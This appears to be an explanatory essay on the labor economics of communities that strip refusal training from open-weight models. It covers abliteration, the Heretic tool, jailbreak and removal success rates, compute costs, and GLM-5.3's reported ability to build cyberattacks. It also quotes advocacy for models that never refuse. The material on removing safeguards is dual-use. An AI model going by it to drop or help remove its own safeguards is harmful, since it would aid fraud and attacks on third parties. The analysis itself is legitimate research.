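# Labor Market Forces Behind Communities That Strip Safety Features from Open Models

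## Safeguards on open-weight models and the work of removing them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. These billions of numbers determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published open-weight models, and most people download them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files. Developers usually train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with explosives or fraud. A loose community removes that training and posts the altered copies, called uncensored models. The people who make and publish these copies (producers, for short) use skill, computing power and hours that they could have spent on something else. Uncensoring is therefore a kind of labor, even when it is unpaid, and economists have tools for studying what makes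 a supply of labor grow or shrink.

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. It learns to refuse in later training. In one common approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and adjusts the weights directly from the human preferences. Both methods store the refusal behavior in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

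A company that runs a model on its own servers can add other defenses, such as filters on prompts or staff who close accounts. A downloaded copy comes with only the safeguards in the weights. The developer cannot recall or patch that copy, because it runs on someone else's machine and never needs to connect to the developer again. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that the developer also cannot see what people do with the old version.

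### Changing the input and changing the weights

Jailbreaking and uncensoring both get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, and people often confuse them. A jailbreak is an input, such as a role-play scenario or a request in the form of a poem, that does this without changing the model's weights. The user has to apply it again in each new conversation, and a hosting company that notices it can block it for all its customers. Uncensoring changes the weights, so after one person has done it, every later user gets a model that rarely refuses, without needing a jailbreak. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of modified models on Hugging Face, makes the same distinction, noting that jailbreaks take expertise to craft and providers may patch them, while an uncensored model is permanent and freely redistributable.

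The distinction between jailbreaking a model and removing its safeguards is less clear in practice, because people can also jailbreak a downloaded model, where no provider will patch the jailbreak. But the distinction affects how often the work has to be repeated. Jailbreaks against a hosted service eventually stop working, so people have to keep finding new ones, whereas an uncensored model keeps working indefinitely and more work is needed only when a developer releases a new model that people want.

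### A short history

Eric Hartford, a software engineer, made the practice widely known in 2023 by publishing uncensored versions of WizardLM and other popular chat models. Hartford used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. This required a practitioner's knowledge of training data and rented high-end hardware. Academic researchers soon showed that it could be done for little money. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites one team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that did much the same to Meta's Llama 2 with about an hour of computation on a consumer graphics card.

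In 2024 Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a paper in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They found that refusal in each of 13 open chat models depended on one narrow feature of the model's internal activity, which they could suppress with little damage to its other abilities. Hobbyists adopted the technique almost immediately under the name abliteration, which now covers a family of methods that edit the weights directly, without extensive retraining.

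Tools that automate the removal of safeguards appeared in late 2025. The best known is Heretic, by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. Michigan Public reports that a run can take as little as a few minutes, and that Hugging Face now lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, said that the task once required a senior data scientist at a leading lab and now requires only a laptop costing about $400. Alice sells safety testing, so Schwartz may be exaggerating, and the laptop claim can only hold for fairly small models.

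Removing the safeguards mostly works. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 representative modified models on unsafe prompts and found that they complied with 80.0 percent on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some of the 14-billion-parameter versions matched or beat 70-billion-parameter ones.

### GLM-5.3 and what is at stake

How much removing safeguards matters depends on what the underlying model can do. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China) launched in August 2026, has become the main example in this debate. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build working cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic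 had restricted to trusted defenders five months earlier because it could do the same.

Vonk (2026) reports the study's results in *Open weights, no brakes*. In one test, the models had to turn a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a complete exploit, code that takes advantage of the bug. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a gap that could easily be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, the two models succeeded 4 and 6 percent of the time, while GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero. In a separate session, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and personally spent less than an hour on it. The model found several unknown bugs and chained them into a web page that reads files off the visitor's computer.

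As released, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests. Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks after launch to finish safety evaluation and hardening. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as lacking "meaningful safeguards" because its refusals were easy to bypass or remove. They tested three methods in simulated scenarios, with 50 runs of each variant. A cover story worked 64 percent of the time, a stronger jailbreak of a kind that Claude's hosted service does not allow worked 92 percent of the time, and abliteration worked every time. The abliterated model refused only 2 to 12 percent of clearly harmful requests and did no worse on science questions.

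Vonk puts the computing cost of that removal at about 2,200 hours on graphics processors, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic's researchers estimated that an experienced team would need closer to 600 hours, or about $1,200. By that estimate, experience would save about $3,200 in computing on a single large model, nearly three quarters of the total, not counting anyone's time. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so outsiders evidently had either the experience or the money.

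The same results limit how much of the danger can be attributed to producers. Someone running the original GLM-5.3 on their own hardware could already succeed in 92 percent of runs with a jailbreak, so in this test abliteration added about four successful runs in every 50. It also adds convenience, because people who download the modified model need no skill at getting round refusals. They do still need somewhere to run it, and GLM-5.3 is far too big for a laptop.

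Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk fairly notes that this request could be both sincere and convenient. Other testers broadly support the claim that the model is dangerous but dispute how close it is to the best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. Irregular, an AI security firm, tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the strongest performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model. Baptista and Chen report that, by Z.ai's own numbers, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on a test of exploit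 building, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0. So GLM-5.3 roughly equals a restricted model from the spring but trails that model's replacement.

Open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months, which is not much protection, and the gap seems to be shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured GLM-5.2 at 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

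No serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, 2026, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose view Blanco (2026) relays in *GLM-5.3*. Lambert sees this as a reason not to ban open models. It is some evidence, but the weights had been out for little more than a month, and investigators who identify an attacker may never learn which model the attacker ran at home. Stronger safeguards would help, but the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes flaws in even the best protections now available for open-weight models.

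### Uses that people defend

Many people want a model that doesn't refuse, and have reasons most would accept. Security research is the clearest case. Defenders routinely turn a suspected flaw into a working attack to prove that the flaw is real, and a model with strict safeguards may refuse to help. Fasano and colleagues themselves say that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders, and Anthropic's trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told reporters that law enforcement may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Fiction writers and people who role-play with chatbots want convincing villains. This group is visible enough that *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included "roleplay" in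 its search terms for modified models.

Evidence of misuse exists too, though it is anecdotal. Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted AI help with scam calls and another recommended Heretic. Nobody, including the producers, knows how much of the use comes from novelists and how much from fraudsters, because the models run on private machines and leave no record with anyone else. Someone who publishes an uncensored model may sincerely have the novelists in mind, but all of these users get the same model.

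### The decision to contribute

A person contributes to this work when what they get out of it outweighs what it costs them. The gains are enjoyment, reputation and sometimes income. Against them stand the computing bill, the legal risk and the time. An hour costs whatever the person would have gained from the best other use of it, which economists call its opportunity cost. For a skilled programmer that might be an hour of paid freelance work, and for a student it might be an hour of video games. With everything converted into money, the person contributes when

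E + R + Y > C + L + (h × w)

where E is enjoyment, R reputation, Y income, C the computing bill and L the legal risk (roughly, the chance of a penalty times its size). The last term multiplies the hours of work, h, by the opportunity cost of one hour, w.

If the job costs a practiced team the estimated $1,200 for GLM-5.3 and also takes 20 hours of somebody's attention at $50 an hour, the rewards have to exceed $2,200, ignoring legal risk. That is a lot for a hobby. For a small model that takes half an hour of attention on a computer the person already owns, the threshold drops to about $25, and mild curiosity is enough reason to do it. An offer of better-paid work elsewhere that doubles w to $100 would raise the threshold by $1,000 for the large model but only $25 for the small one.

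Economists measure how strongly people respond to pay with the elasticity of labor supply, which is the percentage change in work supplied divided by the percentage change in pay. Suppose a group of skilled people spends 500 hours a month on approved safety testing for AI companies. If the companies raise their pay by 20 percent and testing rises to 600 hours, also a 20 percent increase, the elasticity is 1. The ratio often can't be calculated for uncensoring models, because many of the people who do it may earn nothing from it, and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

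Of the 100 extra hours of testing, perhaps 70 came from television, sleep and other jobs, and 30 from uncensoring. Those 30 hours are diversion, a fall in uncensoring work caused by a rise in some other paid or approved activity. The companies would see testing rise by a fifth in response to their money, while uncensoring fell by only 3 percent, from 1,000 hours to 970.

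## Who does the work and how automation changed it

Nobody records the hours people spend uncensoring models, so researchers have to infer the work from what producers publish. The AI security company 10a Labs released the most detailed attempt so far, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that tend to mark such models, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 known producers had posted. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold a model's files) and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them, which rejected 30.3 percent as false positives. The remaining 12,360 dated from January 2024 to early March 2026 and consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges (blends of an uncensored model with other models) and 178 datasets.

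No human checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, and 10a Labs acknowledges that it did not measure how many of the accepted repositories were mistakes or how many real ones were missed. A check would have taken fairly little work. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the author labeled 300 model answers by hand before choosing an AI model to grade the rest. The five candidates agreed with those labels between 57.3 and 99.3 percent of the time. GPT-5 agreed most often, which is mildly reassuring, but it was judging whether an answer complies with a request. The count of producers depends on a different task, deciding whether a repository contains original work. If GPT-5 mistook 5 percent of repackaged copies for originals, more than 400 of the 3,471 repositories counted as original would actually be copies.

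### Producers and repackagers

Repackagers take a model that someone else has uncensored and convert it to formats that are smaller or easier to use. A model with 8 billion parameters normally takes up about 16 gigabytes. Storing each parameter less precisely can cut that to about a quarter, with some loss of accuracy, so that the model fits on an ordinary laptop.

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 repackagers. Because 24 percent of the producers also repackaged, that makes about 1,800 accounts. The number of people could be higher or lower, since one person can run several accounts and the largest repackager describes itself as a team. The search left out private repositories and other sites, including ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face.

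Most producers barely take part. 61 percent of them published a single uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31 percent of the originals. The rest of the distribution follows approximately from those two figures:

| Producers | Accounts | Originals | Originals per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published one model | 644 | 644 | 1 |
| Published several, outside the top 22 | 389 | 1,751 | 4.5 |
| Top 22 | 22 | 1,076 | 49 |

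Half of the originals therefore come from a middle group of a few hundred accounts with four or five models each. These producers attract little attention. Their output goes beyond a single experiment but doesn't suggest a full-time job.

Repackaging is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, and one of them made 36 percent. The operator of another says it belongs to the same team as the largest, so there may be only two operations here. The largest runs a partly automated conversion system and takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. Its output depends on what users ask for, and each extra copy takes very little of anyone's time. The 8,164 copies probably took much less labor than the 3,471 originals.

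Each original has 2.4 repackaged copies on average, but one producer raises that figure considerably. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the most prolific producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original, while everyone else's originals average about 1.9. Repackagers evidently prefer some originals to others, and many originals may have no copies at all.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published in October 2025, shows a similar pattern in an earlier and looser sample of 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, up to September 9, 2025. The same repackager leads in both studies, and the top 20 accounts held 54 percent of the repositories in the earlier one. The difference between 8,608 and 12,360 does not measure six months of growth, because the earlier study did not separate originals from copies, started from 2023, and included "roleplay" in its search terms, which can equally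 describe a model with its safeguards intact.

Unlike 10a Labs, the earlier study tested whether models with these labels live up to them. Average compliance with unsafe requests rose from 19.2 to 80.0 percent, which suggests that most do. (10a Labs quotes 74.1 percent for the modified models, but that comes from a September preprint, and the published article gives 80.0.) The 20 modified models varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. Some producers are evidently better at removing safety features than others, or had easier models to work with.

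### Why downloads are not users

The Hugging Face download counts in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* add up to 43.1 million, excluding 837 repositories with no figure. This total is not a count of people. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads by itself on the same date.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site measures downloads by counting server requests for certain files in each repository, by default a small settings file. The count includes requests that only check the file, perhaps to see whether it has changed, without fetching it. In GGUF, the most common format for repackaged models, requests for every model file count, so someone who copies a whole repository containing ten compressed versions of one model adds ten downloads. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures do not exclude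 repeat downloads by the same user. Organizations on the most expensive plan can buy logs that would let them count unique downloaders, but only for their own models.

Hugging Face's download figures can overstate or understate how many people use a model. A hobbyist who rents a fresh cloud computer every evening for a month and loads the same model each time adds 30 downloads, while a small company that downloads the model once and puts it on 30 employees' laptops adds only one. The figures also leave out uncensored models that people get from Ollama, a program with its own model library. Nobody outside Hugging Face can tell whether the overcount or the undercount is larger.

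Even the published breakdowns need careful reading. The abstract of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* attributes over 60 percent of downloads to the top 5 percent of providers, while the body attributes 60.6 percent to the top five accounts and 85.8 percent to the top 20. Five percent of the 1,303 accounts would be about 65 accounts, whose share would have to be at least 85.8 percent, so the abstract must mean five accounts. The article also reports that compressed models account for only 10.1 percent of tracked downloads, which would make repackagers much less important than 10a Labs believes, yet it attributes 21.5 percent to the largest repackager alone. Both figures can be true only if they cover different sets of models, or if most of that account's downloads were of uncompressed files.

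Download counts are a poor guide to how many people a producer reaches, though they may still help with rough comparisons between similar models. Producers can see these counts and may well care about them.

### Heretic and the fall in required skill

Before November 2025, a producer needed a working knowledge of how language models are built and some programming skill. Weidmann's tool, Heretic, reduced the job to a single command for many models. Economists would call this a shock to required skill. When little else changes at the same time, researchers can use people's response to such a shock to see how much a lack of skill had been holding them back.

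A tool like this lowers the cost of a producer's time in two ways. It reduces the hours needed, and because it runs with a single command, it lets students and casual hobbyists do the work. Their time is usually cheaper than that of people who understand the internals of language models.

10a Labs found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, 55.5 percent of that month's originals. Producers made about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The running total of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored in other ways on Hugging Face, according to research by the counterterrorism consortium NCITE cited by Michigan Public.

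Heretic's users were also more likely to make a second model. Among them, 48.7 percent stopped after one, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used fine-tuning methods. Heretic's users averaged 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for users of one common kind of fine-tuning. The real gap may be wider, because someone who first tried Heretic in February 2026 had only a few weeks to make a second model before the data ended, while someone who fine-tuned a model in early 2024 had two years.

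10a Labs credits Heretic with expanding the pool of producers to over 1,055, but its own figures don't fully support that. Producers made 338 originals a month after the release, or about 1,520 in total. If 54 percent of these came from Heretic, the share 10a Labs gives for early 2026, Heretic was used to make about 820 models. At 4.6 models per account, fewer than 180 accounts made them, while the pool of producers grew by about 415. Even if every Heretic user was a newcomer, more than half of the newcomers used something else, or used Heretic and left no sign of it.

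Some of those newcomers would have turned up anyway. The running total had been rising by about 29 producers a month, which would have added about 130 over another four and a half months. It actually rose by about 92 a month, so the rate of entry roughly tripled. Heretic could directly account for a fair part of the increase, but not all of it.

The surge in output came from very few people. About 90 accounts made more than one model with Heretic, and together they made some 730. One account used the tool on 72 model families in 79 days. At least part of the surge came from a small group working much faster, rather than from new people joining.

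Output is also a bad measure of labor when the labor per model has just fallen sharply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an original took ten hours by the older methods and takes half an hour of attention with Heretic. The 89 models a month before the release would have taken 890 hours, and the 180 or so Heretic models a month afterwards would have taken 90. The count of originals nearly quadrupled, but the hours of skilled effort behind them may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

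### Other explanations for the jump

Heretic's effect is hard to isolate because other things changed over the same months. Output also depends on the supply of new models to uncensor. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that output jumped after major open-weight releases in 2023 and that growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable models came out. More notable releases after November 2025 could have raised output without any new tool. 10a Labs itself attributes part of the increase to a broader choice of base models.

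The timing does not fit this explanation very well. Much of the broadening came from Chinese developers, mainly Alibaba, whose Qwen models make up 80 percent of the Chinese-origin repositories. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed slightly below that. So the biggest change in the mix had ended months before Heretic appeared. And the account that covered 72 model families in 79 days could hardly have been working only on new releases. It was probably also working through older models that nobody had thought worth the effort, as one would expect if the work had suddenly become easier.

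Differences in labeling may also exaggerate the growth. 10a Labs found its models mainly by searching for telltale words, and a well-known tool like Heretic gives people an obvious word to put in a model's name. If Heretic users label their work more consistently than earlier producers did, the search would have missed a larger share of the older models, and some of the apparent growth would come from that difference. The size of this effect is unknown, but labeling habits clearly vary a lot, since 38 percent of all originals carry no indication of which tool made them.

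The missing labels also make it harder to compare Heretic with other methods. If the same 54 percent share applies, about 155 originals per month after the release had no visible connection to Heretic, well above the old total of 89 for all methods combined. Other methods may have grown at the same time, which would point to a common cause such as new base models or rising demand, or many of those 155 may have been unlabeled Heretic models.

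A 22-month average could also hide a rising trend. If output had climbed from 30 a month to 150 by October 2025, the average would still be about 90, but the jump to 338 would be much less impressive. As a rough check, November's 132 Heretic models were 55.5 percent of that month's total, which leaves about 106 made by other means. If few people had switched tools in that first month, 106 is a decent estimate of the underlying rate, and it is only slightly above the 22-month average of 89. That makes a steep rise less likely but doesn't rule one out.

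Finally, four and a half months is a short time. New tools attract people who want to try them once, and a backlog of older models can only be cleared once, so both would push the early numbers above the long-run level. Some evidence suggests that interest had not faded by spring. Alice, the AI security company, told reporters in May that Heretic had been gaining popularity since February on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But interest in a tool doesn't necessarily mean a steady flow of new models, and 10a Labs' data stop in early March.

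Heretic still looks like the cause of the sudden start, since it is hard to think of another reason for a method to go from nothing to more than half of all originals in one month. Monthly output rose by about 249 models, and models with a visible link to Heretic account for about 180 of that increase, or nearly three quarters. Heretic's true contribution is lower if many of their makers would otherwise have used older methods, and higher if many Heretic models went unlabeled. The case that Heretic affected the number of people involved is much weaker.

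AI agents could further lower the skill required. There is no direct evidence yet of agents uncensoring models by themselves, but Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that AI made a comparably difficult hobby, reconstructing the code of video games, so easy that one community closed.

### What still takes skill or money

Basic removal of safety features is now quick for popular models of moderate size. Curry (2026), in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*, describes researchers using ready-made tools to do it to Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Removing the features well takes longer, as does removing them from the largest models.

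The evidence on quality comes mainly from *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026). Young used Heretic 2.0 to run several removal methods, with the same limit on searching, on five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer release from the same developer. An AI judge counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. If developers were steadily getting better at protecting their models, the newer release in each pair should have kept more of its refusals.

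The results varied widely. With the older family of methods, the newer release refused anywhere from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more than its predecessor. With Heretic's current default method, it refused anywhere from 26 points less to 34 points more. One attempt on Gemma 4 left the model refusing more than it had before modification. The individual numbers are shaky because Young ran the default method only once per model, and someone with a bigger computing budget could have got further. Still, the spread is informative. One command will produce a modified model, but how much that model still refuses depends on the original model and how the person modified it. An experienced producer is more likely to notice a poor result and try again.

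A beginner may not notice that Heretic's measurements of an edited model can be misleading. The tool estimates its success by looking for stock phrases of refusal in short stretches of text, and Young found that this count differed from the AI judge's by an average of 7 percentage points per model. The errors went in both directions and roughly canceled out across models, but that doesn't help someone who has made only one. A model could also pass the tool's quick measure of how much an edit has changed it and still have lost a good part of its ability.

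Finding out what an edit has damaged requires proper tests, which cost more than the edit. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) puts a full benchmark evaluation of one 7-billion-parameter model at 4 to 6 hours on a graphics processor. At about $2 an hour, the rate implied by the cost estimates for GLM-5.3, that is $8 to $12. This is a trivial sum for one small model, but it starts to add up for a producer who releases dozens or tries several versions of each and keeps the best, and larger models cost more to test. Even that evaluation used only three benchmarks, which, according to the paper, could miss damage to abilities such as following instructions or keeping track of a long conversation.

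Published models show signs of uneven workmanship. In the 20-model test in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2.6 percent of the modified models' answers were nonsense and another 0.6 percent were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. Some of the most compliant models came from makers who had combined methods, either by following abliteration with further training or by merging several uncensored models. Those approaches take more judgment than running a tool with its default settings. Microsoft's Phi models also became less popular with producers, falling from 3.5 to 1.4 percent of the sample even as new versions came out. The paper suggests that their safeguards are harder to remove, though producers may have found them less interesting.

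Model size is the larger obstacle. The biggest models in Young's study had about 32 billion parameters, which a single high-end graphics processor can handle. GLM-5.3 is far larger, and uncensoring it cost about $4,400 in computing. Heretic doesn't eliminate that cost, so a hobbyist would have to pay it, find a sponsor or borrow an employer's machines.

Most producers avoid the problem by working on small models. In 10a Labs' study, 41 percent of the repositories involve models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the most common size in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was 8.1 billion, which suits a good gaming PC. The growth figures count an uncensored copy of a three-year-old 7-billion-parameter chatbot as one original, the same as an uncensored GLM-5.3. The jump from 89 to 338 a month shows that many more people can now do the easy version of the job, or that the same people can do more of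 it. It provides very little evidence about the supply of labor for the few models that could cause serious harm, where skill still saves thousands of dollars.

### Reliance on one developer

Heretic's users need less skill because its developers have built the expertise into the tool. If thousands of models depend on one program, and that program depends on one person, the supply could be more fragile than one would expect from the number of producers.

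Weidmann announced on July 5, 2026, that he expected to become unable to develop software. He died in late November, according to Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead* (2026). His last post on GitHub is dated November 28. Others have continued the project, and they did not need anyone's permission because its code is public.

It is too early to say how well they will manage. Existing copies of Heretic still work on the models they already support, and uncensored models already published are unaffected. Supporting new models will be harder, because developers change how they build and train them and somebody has to adapt the tool each time. Weidmann was not the only person with relevant knowledge, though. Young's study draws on test reports that practitioners had filed with the project on GitHub, which shows that people were examining its results closely in public. The July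 announcement also gave other contributors almost five months to prepare, so the project's survival would be weaker evidence about what happens when a lead developer leaves without warning. How quickly Heretic supports the next few major open-weight releases will be a better test.

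## Why people do it without pay

For a producer who earns nothing, enjoyment and reputation have to outweigh the time, money and any other drawbacks. Enjoyment here includes the use someone gets from the model and the satisfaction of acting on a belief. The costs were once considerable. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford puts one training run for the smallest of the 2023 WizardLM releases at about 26 hours on a rented machine with four high-end graphics processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that is about $208, and Hartford also released two larger versions. The essay lists donation addresses, but anyone could download the models for free.

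There seems to be no survey of the people who make uncensored models. The two large counts of these models relied on repositories and did not include questions to the makers. Evidence about their motives therefore has to come from statements by a few prominent makers and from research on people who do similar work. Neither source is very good. People who write essays about uncensoring tend to have a cause, while someone who casually uploaded one model has probably never explained why.

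### Interviews with people who attack models

The closest research is about jailbreaking. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave, held in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. Half the participants had a postgraduate degree, including eight with doctorates. The participants' employers included Microsoft, Google and a cannabis farm. Twenty-four of the 28 were men. The researchers approached 12 people who were not, but only four agreed to take part.

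Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video, a little under an hour per person, and attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages. They stopped at 28 people because new interviews were adding little. One interviewee joined the team partway through and helped with the labeling, which gave the researchers an insider's knowledge but also meant that one of their subjects was analyzing the data. They deliberately avoid precise counts, using "most" for more than 14 participants and "many" or "several" for 7 to 13. The study can show which motives exist and roughly which are common, but not what percentage of jailbreakers want a job.

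Most participants attacked models in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it or were curious. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in public, including one who wanted people to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Some did this work for a living, and another hoped to, saying, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many also mentioned attention on social media as a motive. One had reached about 100,000 people by getting ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of Chaucer.

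None of the people Inie and colleagues studied admitted to wanting to hurt anyone, but the study would have found almost no malice even if half of all jailbreakers were malicious. The researchers call the activity red teaming, a term from military exercises in which a friendly team plays the enemy, and they define it as non-malicious. They also recruited people who shared their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that a participant would be unlikely to confess to a crime.

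It also covers a different activity. The participants wrote prompts, and the definition requires manual work, which excludes running an automated tool such as Heretic. Many of them wanted to expose weaknesses so that companies would avoid building unsafe products. An uncensored model may incidentally prove that a safeguard is weak, but most people download it to use it. Some people surely do both kinds of work, but how many is unknown.

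### Curiosity, skill and reputation

Of the jailbreakers' motives, curiosity applies most readily to producers, since both groups are experimenting with a new technology to see what it does. Apart from the professionals, most of Inie and colleagues' participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" on something they had not really meant to try. Someone like that gives up little by spending the time, which would otherwise go to another hobby, and a better-paid job would draw them away only if it left them less free time.

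New models and methods keep people curious. Stronger safeguards could too, because some people enjoy a challenge. Their curiosity should fade with repetition. 10a Labs found that 61 percent of producers published only one model, which fits people who wanted to see whether they could do it, but also people who needed only one model. Automation may also make the work less fun, as it did for the video game community that closed after AI made its hobby too easy. But Heretic's users were more likely than others to make a second model, so either they still enjoy the work or the puzzle was never what attracted them.

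The best-known survey of volunteer programmers, *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005), supports the emphasis on enjoyment. Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf asked 684 developers on 287 open-source projects to choose up to three main reasons for contributing. About 45 percent chose intellectual stimulation and 41 percent improving their skills, while 59 percent needed the software themselves, at work or elsewhere. Only 11 percent chose reputation among other open-source developers, and 18 percent chose professional status. How creative people felt on a project was the best predictor of how many hours they spent on it.

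These respondents resemble the producers of 2023 fairly closely. Both groups had technical skills, worked on a shared technology and gave the results away. They have much less in common with someone who runs Heretic once, who writes no code, learns little and has few chances to feel creative. Open-source developers also benefit from publishing because users report bugs and sometimes fix them. A producer might get a complaint that the model outputs nonsense, but is unlikely to get a repaired copy.

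The low score for reputation is a little surprising, given the standard economic explanation of open source. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) that unpaid work can be an investment. A programmer who writes good code in public may later get a better job, shares in a company or easier access to investors. They expected this incentive to be strongest when the right people can see the work, when effort strongly affects the result, and when the result reveals a lot about the programmer's talent.

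Uncensoring a model by hand in 2023 met those conditions reasonably well. Heretic weakened the last two. If a student and a senior engineer can run the same command and get similar results, an employer learns very little from either. Someone who writes the tool, or cleanly uncensors a very large model, still shows unusual ability. Automation has probably shifted the career rewards from ordinary producers to toolmakers and a few specialists, which matters because the most capable models still need specialists. Rankings and press coverage would strengthen the career motive. It weakens when employers disapprove of the work, and a producer who uses a pseudonym can't list the work on a résumé without revealing who they are.

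Bug hunters, who look for security flaws and report them for a reward, also ranked reputation among the least important benefits in a 2023 study by Omer Akgul and colleagues, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*. Money and learning ranked highest. Akgul's team asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24.

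We can't apply the result for money to producers, because bug hunters chose an activity that pays. The result for learning is more useful, since it agrees with the open-source survey and with one jailbreaker, who spoke of needing to understand the new models quickly to keep working in the field. I would be more careful with the result for reputation, because few people like to tell a researcher that they want to be admired.

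### Personal use

Hartford's essay gives the example of a novelist who needs a model's help writing villains who rape, torture and murder. Hartford also defends erotic roleplay as a legitimate and legal use. One commenter on the essay said its loftier arguments were a cover for wanting erotic roleplay. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true, and a person could have both motives. Michigan Public reports that the owners of several X accounts said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography.

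This motive depends heavily on what ordinary models refuse. More people have a reason to look for an alternative when a developer's model refuses harmless scenes. Allowing adults to write explicit fiction would remove the reason for some uncensoring, and the developer could do this without changing its rules on weapons or malware.

Most people who want an uncensored model for their own use can download an existing one, which gives them less reason to make one. Personal use therefore creates many more users than producers. It also doesn't explain why producers publish their models, since a private copy would work just as well for them. But uploading is easy, so a little generosity or interest in the download count may be enough to motivate it.

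Users can also encourage producers directly. Hartford wrote the essay because many people had asked how the models were made. One commenter offered the use of "some hefty hardware" and asked for help with an uncensored model for programming. Such an offer reduces the producer's computing bill and shows some appreciation.

### The case for user control

Other motives come from beliefs about who should decide what a model will do. Some producers dislike the values developers chose, while others object to developers choosing values at all. Hartford makes both arguments.

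Many open chat models built in 2023 were trained on answers written by ChatGPT and picked up its refusals. Hartford thought those refusals reflected American popular culture, American law and a liberal political slant, and that one company's choices were spreading to models it had not made. Hartford argued that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each be able to have a model that suits their values. That requires what Hartford calls composable alignment, in which people start from an uncensored model, one with no built-in refusals, and add the values they want.

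A simpler argument in Hartford's essay is about control: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares a model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which all do what their owners tell them to. He also argues that wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one, and that the person who acts is responsible for the act. But he accepts that a public chatbot should resist dangerous questions, and he calls OpenAI's alignment "pretty good" for general purposes.

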